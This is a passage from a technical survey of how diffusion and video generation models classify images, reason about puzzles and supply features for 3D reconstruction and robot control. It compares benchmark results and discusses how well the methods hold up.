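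The errors vary far more between noisy pictures than between prompts. If the researchers tested "cat" with light noise and "dog" with heavy noise, the difference in noise would give "dog" a much lower error. Both teams therefore use the same noisy pictures for every prompt. Clark and Jaini found that they then needed about 100 times fewer noise samples, and that dropping implausible classes early saved a further factor of 8 to 10.

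The method is still very slow. With Stable Diffusion on one consumer graphics card, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify a photograph into one of 37 pet breeds. A photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, took about 1,000 seconds and roughly 100,000 passes through the U-Net. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take more than a year and a half, so the researchers tested 2,000. Using a small CLIP model to shortlist 20 classes cut the time to 150 seconds per photograph and raised accuracy from 61.4 to 62.6 percent.

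Without the shortlist, Stable Diffusion scored slightly higher on ImageNet than the small CLIP model (58.2 percent) and much lower than a large OpenCLIP model (76.8 percent). It also beat a classifier that Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues had trained on Stable Diffusion's activations using labelled photographs, which scored 56.6 percent. That classifier used activations from the middle of the U-Net. Using a linear probe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got 55.8 percent from Stable Diffusion's middle block and 64.7 percent from a block three places later. The whole model may therefore have beaten the classifier because the classifier used a poorly chosen layer.

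The ImageNet-trained diffusion transformer's score of 79.1 percent is close to those of ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. ResNet-101, a convolutional network, scored 77.7 percent, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, scored 81.2. A diffusion transformer can thus classify images well even though Chen, Liu and colleagues found that giving such a model labels weakens the class information in its activations. The model seems to learn what pictures of each class look like when given the label, without having to identify the class itself.

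### Shape and texture

People usually recognise objects by shape, while many image classifiers rely on texture. Researchers can test which one a model uses with altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Clark and Jaini measured how often models named the shape correctly in such pictures. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, scored 84.4 percent and Stable Diffusion scored 72.5 percent. ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters, scored 68.7 percent and CLIP scored 51.6 percent.

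Shape bias is a slightly different measure, because it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, report that when Imagen gave one of the two conflicting answers, it chose the shape 99 percent of the time, a measure called shape bias. Its errors on 17 sets of unusual pictures also overlapped with people's errors more than chance would predict, with an agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

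Clark and Jaini think that denoising itself removes the bias towards texture, which is plausible because noise hides fine texture before it hides an outline. But the preference for shape might then come from the noise added during the test rather than from anything distinctive the model has learned. Resolution may matter too. Clark and Jaini used only the part of Imagen that works on 64 × 64 pixel images, which contain little fine texture. Stable Diffusion works at 512 × 512 and still outscored CLIP and ViT-22B, so low resolution can't explain the whole effect, although it may explain part of Imagen's lead over Stable Diffusion.

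### Avoiding shortcuts

Texture is an example of a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but can fail elsewhere. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether diffusion classifiers rely on shortcuts less than ordinary classifiers do. They trained every model from scratch so that differences in earlier training data could not affect the comparison, and they chose settings without using pictures on which the shortcut was known to fail.

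The alternatives were ordinary ResNet classifiers and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. In the table, "hard cases" means the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it means slides from a hospital not in the training data. Each column for the alternatives gives the best score among them.

| Dataset | What may mislead a classifier | Diffusion, hard cases | Alternatives, hard cases | Diffusion, ordinary test | Alternatives, ordinary test |
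|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Background | 79.4% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 69.4% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | Hospital | 90.8% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | Region and date | 35.8% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 52.1% |

The diffusion classifier did best on the hard cases in all four datasets, but its margin ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CelebA, it was also less accurate on the ordinary test.

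Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the training loss. An ordinary classifier can label most of the birds correctly from the background. Its loss on those pictures is then small, so it learns little more from them. A diffusion model has to account for the whole picture, so it keeps learning about the bird.

They support this with an experiment on classifying online comments. The generative classifier, a language model, scored 61.4 percent on the hardest group of comments by comparing how probable each comment was under each label. The same architecture scored 35.7 percent when trained only to predict the label, and 35.4 percent when trained to generate the comment as well. The benefit came from modelling the input separately for each label and comparing the results, not from learning to generate by itself. If this also holds for images, a classifier trained on a diffusion model's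 activations would not necessarily avoid shortcuts, even if the whole model did.

Two other explanations account for less of the result. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, far more than any of the ResNets, but making the ResNets larger helped little or not at all. The diffusion models also used an autoencoder trained on other pictures. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with PCA, accuracy on the hard cases fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent for Waterbirds but rose from 90.8 to 93.8 percent for Camelyon. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the largest gain, on Waterbirds, but the diffusion classifier still led by a wide margin without it.

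A simple model shows when the approach should fail. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The true feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation s, while the shortcut equals y 90 percent of the time and −y otherwise. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the shortcut, this is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. With s = 0.15, the true feature's weight is 2/0.0225 = 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. With s = 0.6, the true feature's weight falls to 2/0.36 = 5.6, and the shortcut counts for almost as much.

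A generative classifier of this kind gives the most weight to whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently, which is the right choice when the true feature is reliable and the shortcut sometimes fails. In simulations with s = 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than an ordinary classifier on both typical and hard cases. Li, Kumar and Pathak say that neither approach is always better and that diffusion models are still too slow to be practical as classifiers.

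### Captions and text encoders

Diffusion models can learn useful features without captions, though captions in the training data may account for much of the recognition in Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' U-Net was trained on images alone, as were the models that Xiang and colleagues probed on CIFAR-10. Chen, Liu and colleagues reached 75.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet after also removing the autoencoder's indirect reliance on labels.

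It is harder to measure how much captions add. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion and on their text-free model under similar conditions:

| Model | Picture size | Prompt | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | Empty | 64.7% |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | Learned | 65.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 256 × 256 | Empty | 41.4% |
| Text-free model | 256 × 256 | None | 61.9% |

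At its usual image size, Stable Diffusion scores about three points higher than the text-free model, but at the smaller size it scores 20 points lower. The text-free model was also trained on ImageNet itself, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions. Learning a suitable prompt added only half a point, which suggests that Stable Diffusion's activations contain most of the information about what an image shows even without the text input.

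Diffusion classifiers depend on text more directly, because a model can't choose between "cat" and "dog" unless it has learned which pictures go with which words. This knowledge might come from the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder from CLIP or OpenCLIP, which learned by matching captions to pictures and may already encode what a cat or a dog looks like. Imagen uses T5, a language model trained only on text. Yet Imagen scored 62.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 61.9 for Stable Diffusion, and 84.3 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.6 for CLIP. So the text encoder doesn't need to have learned from pictures, because a diffusion model can learn the connection between words and pictures from its own captioned training data.

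A good text encoder isn't sufficient either. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the large OpenCLIP model use the same text encoder, but OpenCLIP was 15 points more accurate on ImageNet. The choice of training pictures may explain part of this gap. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered out small or unattractive pictures, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues calculate that only 3.4 percent of ImageNet's test photographs would have passed these filters.

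## Reasoning about relations, composition and rules

A model can recognise a mug and some grass without distinguishing a mug in the grass from grass in a mug, so tests of reasoning cover more than object recognition. The simplest tests check binding, which means attaching each attribute to the right object, such as "large" to a sphere and "small" to a cylinder. Others check relations between objects, and the hardest require a model to follow a rule through many steps, as in solving a maze.

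A diffusion model may pass a test of reasoning about relations or rules because it has an internal representation of the relation or rule that other systems could reuse. Only this explanation would support the idea of a semantic latent space. A video model might instead work out the answer across the frames it generates, much as people write out the steps of a calculation. Many commercial systems also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and that model may have solved the problem before generation began.

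### Matching captions to pictures

Diffusion classifiers choose the class name that best helps the model remove noise from a picture. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to full captions, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. One of its tests came from *Winoground* (2022), a set of 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Most models at the time did no better than chance on it.

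Choosing a caption for a picture worked well, but choosing a picture for a caption did not, because some pictures are easier to denoise whatever the caption. Krojer and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the error without any text:

score(x, w) = E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, w)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²]

where x is the picture, w is the caption and the lowest score wins. Suppose a caption reduces the matching picture's error from 21.0 to 20.0 and a simpler picture's error from 15.3 to 15.2. The simpler picture has the lower error, but the caption helps ten times as much with the matching one. On a task with ten similar photographs to choose from, the correction raised accuracy from 11.1 to 61.5 percent.

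The table compares the corrected method with OpenCLIP:

| Test | Chance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, choosing captions | 25% | 37.5% | 30.3% |
| Winoground, choosing pictures | 25% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| CLEVR (simple 3D shapes) | 50% | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 62.9% | 59.2% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 50.0% | 50.3% |

Stable Diffusion did somewhat better than OpenCLIP at binding attributes, but both were at chance on ARO's relations. Both were well below chance at choosing the right picture for Winoground captions. A model gets credit only if it chooses correctly for both captions in a pair, so one that always picks the same picture scores zero. The correction evidently doesn't remove all of Stable Diffusion's bias toward easy pictures.

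Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found a similar pattern when their diffusion classifier chose between two captions. It scored 46.1 percent when the captions swapped objects but only 29.2 percent when they swapped relations. Its overall score was 38.5 percent, higher than the OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder. Since the text encoder can't explain the difference, the researchers conclude that Stable Diffusion is better at connecting words to the right parts of a picture.

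However, Winoground also tests skills other than composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled the skills its examples require and found that many need common sense or the ability to spot small, blurred objects. Krojer and colleagues also looked for examples that Stable Diffusion got right and CLIP-type models got wrong, and found no sign that the models' abilities were complementary. They suspect that much of the ability comes from the text encoder.

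Training can improve the matching. Krojer and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs paired with true captions and with false ones such as "Goats keep watch on a herd of men". This raised its CLEVR score to 73.3 percent, and people judged its pictures closer to the prompt almost twice as often as the original model's. But in a smaller comparison, the model scored 35.0 percent on Winoground when tuned on the true captions alone and 30.8 percent when the false ones were added, so the improvement may come mostly from better captions.

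### When a good generator is a poor judge

Krojer and colleagues found that SDXL, a newer model and a better generator, scored below Stable Diffusion 2.1 on nearly every matching test. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether better generators are better at matching, comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium with five CLIP models on ten benchmarks with 33 tasks.

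Stable Diffusion 3 was the best model at judging positions, so poor results on relations are not inherent to diffusion models. CLIP models were usually better at recognising objects, their attributes and their number. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 39 percent overall, against 43 percent for the earlier versions, although it is much better at drawing complex scenes.

Jeong and colleagues suspected that the benchmark pictures looked too different from the ones Stable Diffusion 3 produces. To test this, they had each model generate pictures from prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", and kept only those that three people all judged correct. The models then had to choose the original prompt over alternatives such as "right of" or "above".

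Models that generated pictures more accurately also matched their own pictures more accurately (a correlation of 0.77). On pictures from the other versions, Stable Diffusion 3's matching accuracy fell by as much as 40 percentage points on some tasks. It therefore judged compositions much better in a familiar style than in an unfamiliar one.

A model might recognise traces of the prompt in its own picture without judging the composition. Jeong and colleagues argue against this because the models matched correct pictures better than incorrect ones, even though both came from the original prompt. That isn't conclusive, since the prompt may have left stronger traces in the pictures that followed it. Some of the samples were also tiny, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 put the objects in the right positions in only 6 of 400 pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 did so in 113.

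The choice of noise level explains part of the difficulty. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3 scored zero at more than half of the timesteps. Jeong and colleagues therefore replaced the usual equal weights with learned ones:

D(c) = Σₜ wₜ · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², where wₜ = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …

The curve was fitted on 5 percent of each benchmark and checked on another 5 percent. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose from 63 to 98 percent on a CLEVR binding task and from 30 to 42 percent on a spatial task. The older versions of Stable Diffusion barely improved.

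An illustration from the study suggests why the weights matter. When a little noise is added, the model restores nearly the same picture whatever the caption. When the picture is almost pure noise, the caption changes the result, but the original picture is lost. The model keeps the picture's structure and still responds to the caption only at intermediate noise levels. Equal weights can therefore hide information the model has about binding, though finding better weights requires some labelled examples.

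### Diffusion features in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures using features from a vision encoder, usually CLIP. CLIP's features often miss details, so researchers have tried adding features from a diffusion model or using those instead.

*Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) feeds frozen Stable Diffusion features to a language model and uses the question as Stable Diffusion's prompt, so the features can focus on the relevant part of the picture. These features worked where CLIP's failed on some questions about fine detail, such as whether a butterfly's feet are visible. The study also found that when the prompt is a caption, the language model can learn to recover the caption from the features. A correct answer may then come from the caption instead of the picture.

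*DiFuse* (2026) measures the benefit in a model that both generates pictures and answers questions about them. It takes activations from the model's own diffusion transformer, aligns them with the visual tokens, and adds them to selected layers of the language model. This raised the average spatial reasoning score by 1.80 points over the same fine-tuning without the diffusion features. The improvement depended on choosing suitable diffusion activations and matching each one to its place in the picture.

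*GenDSR* (2026) answers questions about moving scenes by adding features from a frozen video generator to those of the usual encoder. One set of added features describes the whole scene, and another emphasises how the activations change over time. A small network sets how much of each to add at every position, depending on the question.

A diffusion model can also help train another model and then be discarded. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) uses one to retrain CLIP so that its features preserve more detail. Putting the retrained CLIP into LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model, helped most on questions that require close inspection.

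These results support the idea of a reusable representation, but mainly of details and layout. The language model still has to combine the features into an answer, as it did when King and colleagues used Veo 3's features for captioning. The comparison in *DiFuse* also doesn't show whether features from another good encoder, such as DINOv2, would have helped as much.

### Video generators on visual puzzles

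Video generators can attempt a puzzle by animating its solution. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, without training it on the tasks. The number of attempts varied, so the success rates below are not directly comparable.

| Task | How success was counted | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 mazes | At least one correct video in ten | 78% |
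| Mirroring a random pattern | One video per pattern, best frame | 4% to 68%, depending on the prompt |
| Mirroring a familiar shape | One video per shape, best frame | 8% to 48%, depending on the prompt |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Twelve videos of one puzzle | 67% |
| Driving a robot to a marked area | Twelve videos of one scene | 58% |
| Filling connected caves with water | Twelve videos of one scene | 17% |
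| Inferring a rule from example grids | Twelve videos of one puzzle | 8% |

The maze result was a large improvement on Veo 2, which scored 14 percent, but ten attempts make success much more likely. If all mazes were equally hard, a 14 percent success rate per video would be enough to solve 78 percent of them at least once in ten attempts.

Veo 3 also completed analogies such as "A is to B as C is to what?" when the change involved colour or size. With three possible answers, it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Taking the most common answer from several attempts made these results even worse, because the errors were systematic and the model tended to rotate or reflect the object about the wrong axis.

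*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on similar problems. Sora 2 scored 40.2 percent on geometric puzzles, such as finding where a reflected ray will land, compared with 35.1 percent for the best language model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sora 2's score came from a majority vote over the video's frames, and the last frame alone gave 33.4 percent. Sora 2 also solved 13.3 percent of mazes, while the three language models solved none.

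Sora 2 scored 1.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring abstract rules from examples. Language models of the time had similar scores, but later ones have scored far higher.

### Harder tests and newer models

Newer benchmarks check the whole process, because a video can end in the right state after an object passes through a wall. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, created 27 tasks with realistic pictures, including mazes, knots and stacking objects. A video's score is

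completeness × average of 1/(xᵣ + 1)

where xᵣ is the number of times it breaks rule r. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once would still score 87.5 out of 100. Even so, the best model, Seedance 2.0, averaged only 51.0, while Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. He, Wei and colleagues selected tasks that some current models could solve and others couldn't, so these scores don't measure performance on puzzles in general.

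Results are much worse on a stricter test. *ViDecide* (2026) reports success rates of 0 to 20 percent for Seedance 2.5 and 0 to 5 percent for Veo 3.1 on several sets of multi-step puzzles, even though human reviewers forgave small errors. Each set had only 20 to 30 samples for these models.

Training video models on reasoning tasks improves their scores considerably. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) introduced VBVR, a large collection of such tasks for training and testing. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on VBVR raised the score of the open model Wan 2.2 from 0.412 to 0.760 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.329 to 0.610 on new ones. Most of the improvement carried over to new tasks, but the model still scored well below people, who scored 0.974 overall.

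Automatic grading needs care when it also guides training. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a vision-language model that approved a flawed maze video because the maze was recognisable and the movement plausible. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead checks whether each video obeys the puzzle's rules.

Writing programs may be a better way to solve such puzzles than generating videos. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) found that AI agents that write programs outperformed video models on the same benchmark, including video models trained on it.

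### Solutions from the prompt rewriter

Wiedemer and colleagues used a service in which a language model rewrites prompts, and they think this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku. To check whether it also solved the other tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself. Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot task, so the rewriter is unlikely to have supplied complete solutions to those tasks. It could still have helped by making the instructions clearer.

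The rewriter probably accounts for most of the success on written problems. Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 98.9 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but its videos often failed to show fully correct working. When Tong and colleagues switched off the rewriter in another video model, Wan 2.5, its accuracy on written problems fell almost to zero.

*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) runs a comparison with prompt rewriting turned off. This is the most direct test of the rewriter's role, and benchmarks could run it routinely on models that allow rewriting to be turned off. The paper also trains a rewriter specifically for reasoning tasks, which deliberately gives part of the reasoning to a language model.

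### Frames or denoising steps

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model reasons from frame to frame. However, most video diffusion models denoise all frames together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. A sequence of frames is also not always necessary, since the image generator Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes by drawing the whole path in one picture, although it failed on irregular mazes.

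Wang, Cai and colleagues decoded the clean-sample estimates of the VBVR-trained Wan model during generation. Early estimates often showed several possible solutions at once, such as two routes through a maze, and all but one later disappeared. They found such alternatives in 72 percent of 200 examples. This alone doesn't prove that the model compares solutions, because an uncertain denoiser will produce a blend of possible videos.

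They then replaced parts of the unfinished video with random noise. Replacing every frame at one denoising step reduced the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame at every step had a much smaller effect, which counts against a strict chain of frames, since losing one frame should disrupt all the later ones. But the comparison is uneven, because replacing every frame erases all progress up to that step, while replacing one frame leaves the others intact.

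Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, measured when the route through a maze is settled during denoising. At each step, they mapped how much movement the clean-sample estimate showed in each cell. On 4 × 4 mazes, the map at step 5 of 40 already had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the final map. Adding fresh noise partway through seldom changed the route much, but starting from different noise often did.

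The model's "plan" may therefore be partly due to chance. Newman and colleagues took advantage of this by starting many videos, scoring their early routes with a program given the locations of the obstacles, and finishing only the best two. This solved 90.7 percent of 4 × 4 mazes, compared with 40.7 percent for random selection. Because the program rejected bad routes, the result doesn't measure the model's reasoning alone.

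Success dropped sharply once the route reached about 12 moves. Starting a new video from the last frame of a successful one, together with early selection, raised accuracy on long mazes from 7 to 67 percent. So frames can support step-by-step reasoning when each new generation starts from a completed state. *Memento* (2026) builds on this idea by writing information about the state into the picture, because a final frame may not show everything the next video needs.

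The studies disagree about how well models correct their mistakes during denoising. Wang, Cai and colleagues show examples of wrong early answers that later became right, and found that generation was most sensitive to disruption around steps 20 to 30. He, Wei and colleagues found that later steps mostly refine early guesses, and Newman and colleagues found the same for mazes. Training may explain some of the difference, since Wang, Cai and colleagues saw more alternative solutions in the VBVR-trained model than in ordinary video generators.

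### Looking for the solution in the activations

Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model represents the solution internally. Wang, Cai and colleagues gave the model pairs of scenes with different objects on a blank background, then copied one layer's activations from one scene into the other at the first denoising step. Copying a single middle layer, between about 15 and 35, could make the model select the other object. They repeated this with ten kinds of object and five random starts.

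They also averaged the activations of layers 20 to 29 across three random starting noises during the first step. This raised the VBVR score from 0.685 to 0.716, and scores also rose for most other combinations of model and benchmark. The middle layers therefore seem to contain task information that is shared across starting noises.

Neither experiment isolates a rule or a route. Copying activations changed which object the model selected, and averaging them could have improved its perception of the scene. A more direct test would be to copy activations between two mazes with the same walls but different goals, then check whether the route changed to suit the copied goal.

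## How well the features carry over to unfamiliar images, 3D scenes and robots

Researchers often choose the layer, noise level and prompt for diffusion features using the same task on which they report their score. That score can be a poor guide to how well the features will work for someone with a new task, few labelled examples and no time to try every setting. A better test of reliability is to choose the settings on one dataset and apply them unchanged to new images or a new task.

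### How searching on the target task raises scores

Write S(c, A) for the score on task A with settings c. A researcher who searches on A reports the highest value, while someone who takes the best settings from task B, c_B, gets S(c_B, A). The difference is

gap = max S(c, A) − S(c_B, A), with the maximum over all settings c

Part of this gap is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. The rest is a real gain, since tasks do need different settings, but getting it requires labelled examples for task A.

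The timestep that scores best on one robot task can score poorly on another. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion Models in Robotic Control* (Shin, Heo and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to process camera images for simulated robots. For a walking robot, features from timestep 200 scored 78.6 out of 100 and features from timestep 0 scored 76.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. For a running robot, timestep 200 scored only 24.7, compared with 50.0 at timestep 0. Timestep 0 averaged 74.3 over all five tasks. Picking the best timestep for each task would raise the average to 75.3 without any improvement in the features.

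Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. On two other sets of robot tasks, Shin and colleagues tested each robot ten times during training and reported its best result. If a robot's true success rate were 60 percent and each test had 25 attempts, the best of ten tests would average about 75 percent. They treated every network the same way, so this affects comparisons between networks less than predictions of how often a robot will succeed.

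Searching is legitimate when it uses only training examples and the final test uses different ones, as in the Policy-Mask method of Listopadov and colleagues. But the score then measures both the features and the search.

### Depth and matching across viewpoints

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared frozen features from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with those of many other networks. They used one low noise level and an empty prompt. They trained a small convolutional read-out for each network to predict depth and the direction each surface faces.

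Stable Diffusion came fairly close to DINOv2 at predicting surface direction. In indoor scenes, its predictions were within 11.25 degrees of the correct direction for 58.3 percent of pixels, compared with 62.0 percent for DINOv2 and 28.9 percent for CLIP. It was further behind on depth, with 82.6 percent of its predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 93.4 percent for DINOv2. DINOv2 had an advantage on these scenes because its developers used several benchmark datasets, including the one these scenes come from, to select its training photographs. However, DINOv2 also led on photographs of single objects.

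A network might describe the visible surface well in each photograph and still describe the same point differently from another angle. To test this, El Banani and colleagues matched patches between two photographs without any training. For a patch p with nearest match q₀ and second-nearest match q₁, they calculated

r = 1 − D(p, q₀)/D(p, q₁)

where D is the cosine distance between features. A high value means that the best match is much better than the alternative. They kept the 1,000 matches with the highest values and counted how many were correct. The table uses the best of four blocks for each network and dataset.

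| Scene and change of viewpoint | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, 0–30° | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Objects, 30–60° | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| Objects, 90–120° | 11.1% | 32.0% |
| Rooms, 0–15° | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Rooms, 30–60° | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Rooms, 60–180° | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stable Diffusion is weak across viewpoints mainly for objects. In rooms, it did better than DINOv2 for viewpoint changes of up to 60 degrees, and both did poorly beyond that. The segmentation model SAM had a similar drop on objects, from 88 to 13 percent, so generative training may not be the cause.

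Stable Diffusion's errors were systematic. On chairs photographed from very different angles, it confused one leg with another and one corner of the seat with another, but it seldom confused a leg with the seat. Its features seem to combine a part's type with its position in the picture, much as DINOv2's features do when it confuses left and right.

The choice of block mattered more for Stable Diffusion than for DINOv2. In rooms with the smallest changes of viewpoint, Stable Diffusion's score ranged from 10.2 to 66.4 percent across the four blocks, while DINOv2's ranged from 25.4 to 47.1 percent. The same block was best for rooms, objects and SPair-71k, so a block chosen on any of these datasets would have worked on the other two.

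The noise level may not carry over as well. On SPair-71k, Stable Diffusion scored 46.4 percent. Tang and colleagues got 59.5 percent from the same model at a higher noise level, averaging over eight draws of noise. DINOv2 scored 56.8 percent, close to its results elsewhere, so a difference in the test probably doesn't explain the gap. Using fixed settings avoids inflated scores, but it can also produce scores that are too low.

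### Reconstructing whole scenes

Man, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Lexicon3D* that diffusion features were much more useful across viewpoints. They projected features from many photographs of each room, taken from known camera positions, onto a 3D model of the room and averaged the features that landed on the same point. They then split the room into two overlapping parts, rotated and shifted one, and trained a transformer to move it back into place.

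The transformer aligned 96.8 percent of the rooms to within 5 centimetres using features from Stable Video Diffusion, compared with 91.7 percent using Stable Diffusion and 82.1 percent using DINOv2. The order reversed when a linear probe classified the object at each point. DINOv2 scored 62.8 percent mIoU, Stable Diffusion 42.6 and Stable Video Diffusion 30.4.

The alignment result is consistent with the findings of El Banani and colleagues, because averaging blends views from many angles before any matching begins, and the transformer can learn to use information that cosine similarity misses. Diffusion features contain precise geometric information, but using it across viewpoints may require known camera positions and a trained matcher.

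Video generators may need less help, because they process several frames together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, froze several video networks and trained a small transformer on features from four frames to predict the 3D position of each visible point, its depth, and the movement of the camera. They compared three layers and four noise levels on a subset of CO3Dv2, a dataset of objects, and kept the chosen settings for DL3DV, a dataset of large and cluttered scenes. The DL3DV results are therefore close to a test on new data without retuning.

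| Features | Point error, objects (lower is better) | Point error, scenes | Camera score, objects (higher is better) | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.508 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.619 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.569 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.736 | 0.660 |
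| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.769 | 0.637 |

Fast3R was trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes. It led narrowly on CO3Dv2, which was in its training data, but Wan led on DL3DV, which Fast3R had not been trained on. This is the best evidence here that a generator's features carry over to new scenes.

The comparison with DINOv2 is less fair, because DINOv2 processes each frame separately and the small transformer has to combine them. V-JEPA processes video, as Wan does, and Wan beat it easily. Size accounts for some of Wan's lead, since a version with 1.3 billion parameters had 30 percent more point error on the CO3Dv2 subset. But CogVideoX did slightly worse with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. The reference answers came from another network, VGGT, so the scores measure agreement with VGGT's reconstructions, not physical measurements.

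### Robots with image generators

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images into movements. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Are Versatile Representation Learners for Control*, trained policies on activations from the first half and bottleneck of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. They also made a second version by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images of household activities and robots. The table shows the simulated robots' success rates in percent. VC-1 and R3M are specialised encoders for robots.

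| Features | Meta-World (handling objects) | Franka-Kitchen (kitchen tasks) | ImageNav (finding a photographed place) | OVMM (finding a named object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's U-Net | 94.4 | 45.0 | 73.9 | 38.7 |
| The same, tuned on related images | 94.9 | 49.9 | 69.5 | 41.9 |
| Stable Diffusion's VAE | 75.5 | 43.7 | 46.6 | – |
| CLIP | 90.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 | 38.7 |
| VC-1 | 92.3 | 47.5 | 70.3 | 40.6 |
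| R3M | 96.0 | 57.6 | 30.6 | – |

R3M was best at the first two tasks and worst at ImageNav, whereas Stable Diffusion did reasonably well on all four. Compared with using only the compressed image (the VAE row), the denoiser added 19 points on Meta-World and 27 on ImageNav, but only about one on Franka-Kitchen.

Gupta and colleagues tuned their settings on Franka-Kitchen, so their score there may be inflated. The tuned version succeeded 49.9 percent of the time at timestep 0 and 35.1 percent at timestep 200. But timestep 0 was also the best overall choice in Shin and colleagues' later tests on different robots, so that setting did carry over.

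In those tests, frozen Stable Diffusion features averaged 68.3 on DeepMind Control, a set of five simulated movement tasks, compared with 52.5 for DINOv2 and 53.1 for VC-1. Most of this lead came from one task, in which an arm must reach a target. Stable Diffusion scored 81.8 on it, DINOv2 22.5 and VC-1 18.3. Without that task, Stable Diffusion averages 65.0, DINOv2 60.1 and VC-1 61.8, and another encoder, Theia, is slightly ahead of all three with 65.5.

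Text captions written by Gemini 2.5 helped little, raising the DeepMind Control average from 68.3 to 68.9 and slightly lowering the score on Adroit, a set of tasks for a robotic hand. For a simulated running robot called "cheetah", the words "cheetah" and "run" didn't match the right parts of the picture. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the difference between simulated scenes and the web photographs the generator was trained on. They raised the DeepMind Control average to 74.3 by learning prompts for each task and adding features to them from another encoder, DINOv2, which accounts for part of the improvement.

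The recipe also did not carry over well to newer generators. On Adroit, the success rate was 58.0 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 30.0 percent with Stable Diffusion 3 and 26.0 percent with Stable Video Diffusion. Shin and colleagues took features from the last layer of Stable Diffusion 3, although middle layers usually work better in transformers, and gave the video model three frames instead of its usual eight. The low scores may be due more to these choices than to the generators.

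### Robots with video generators

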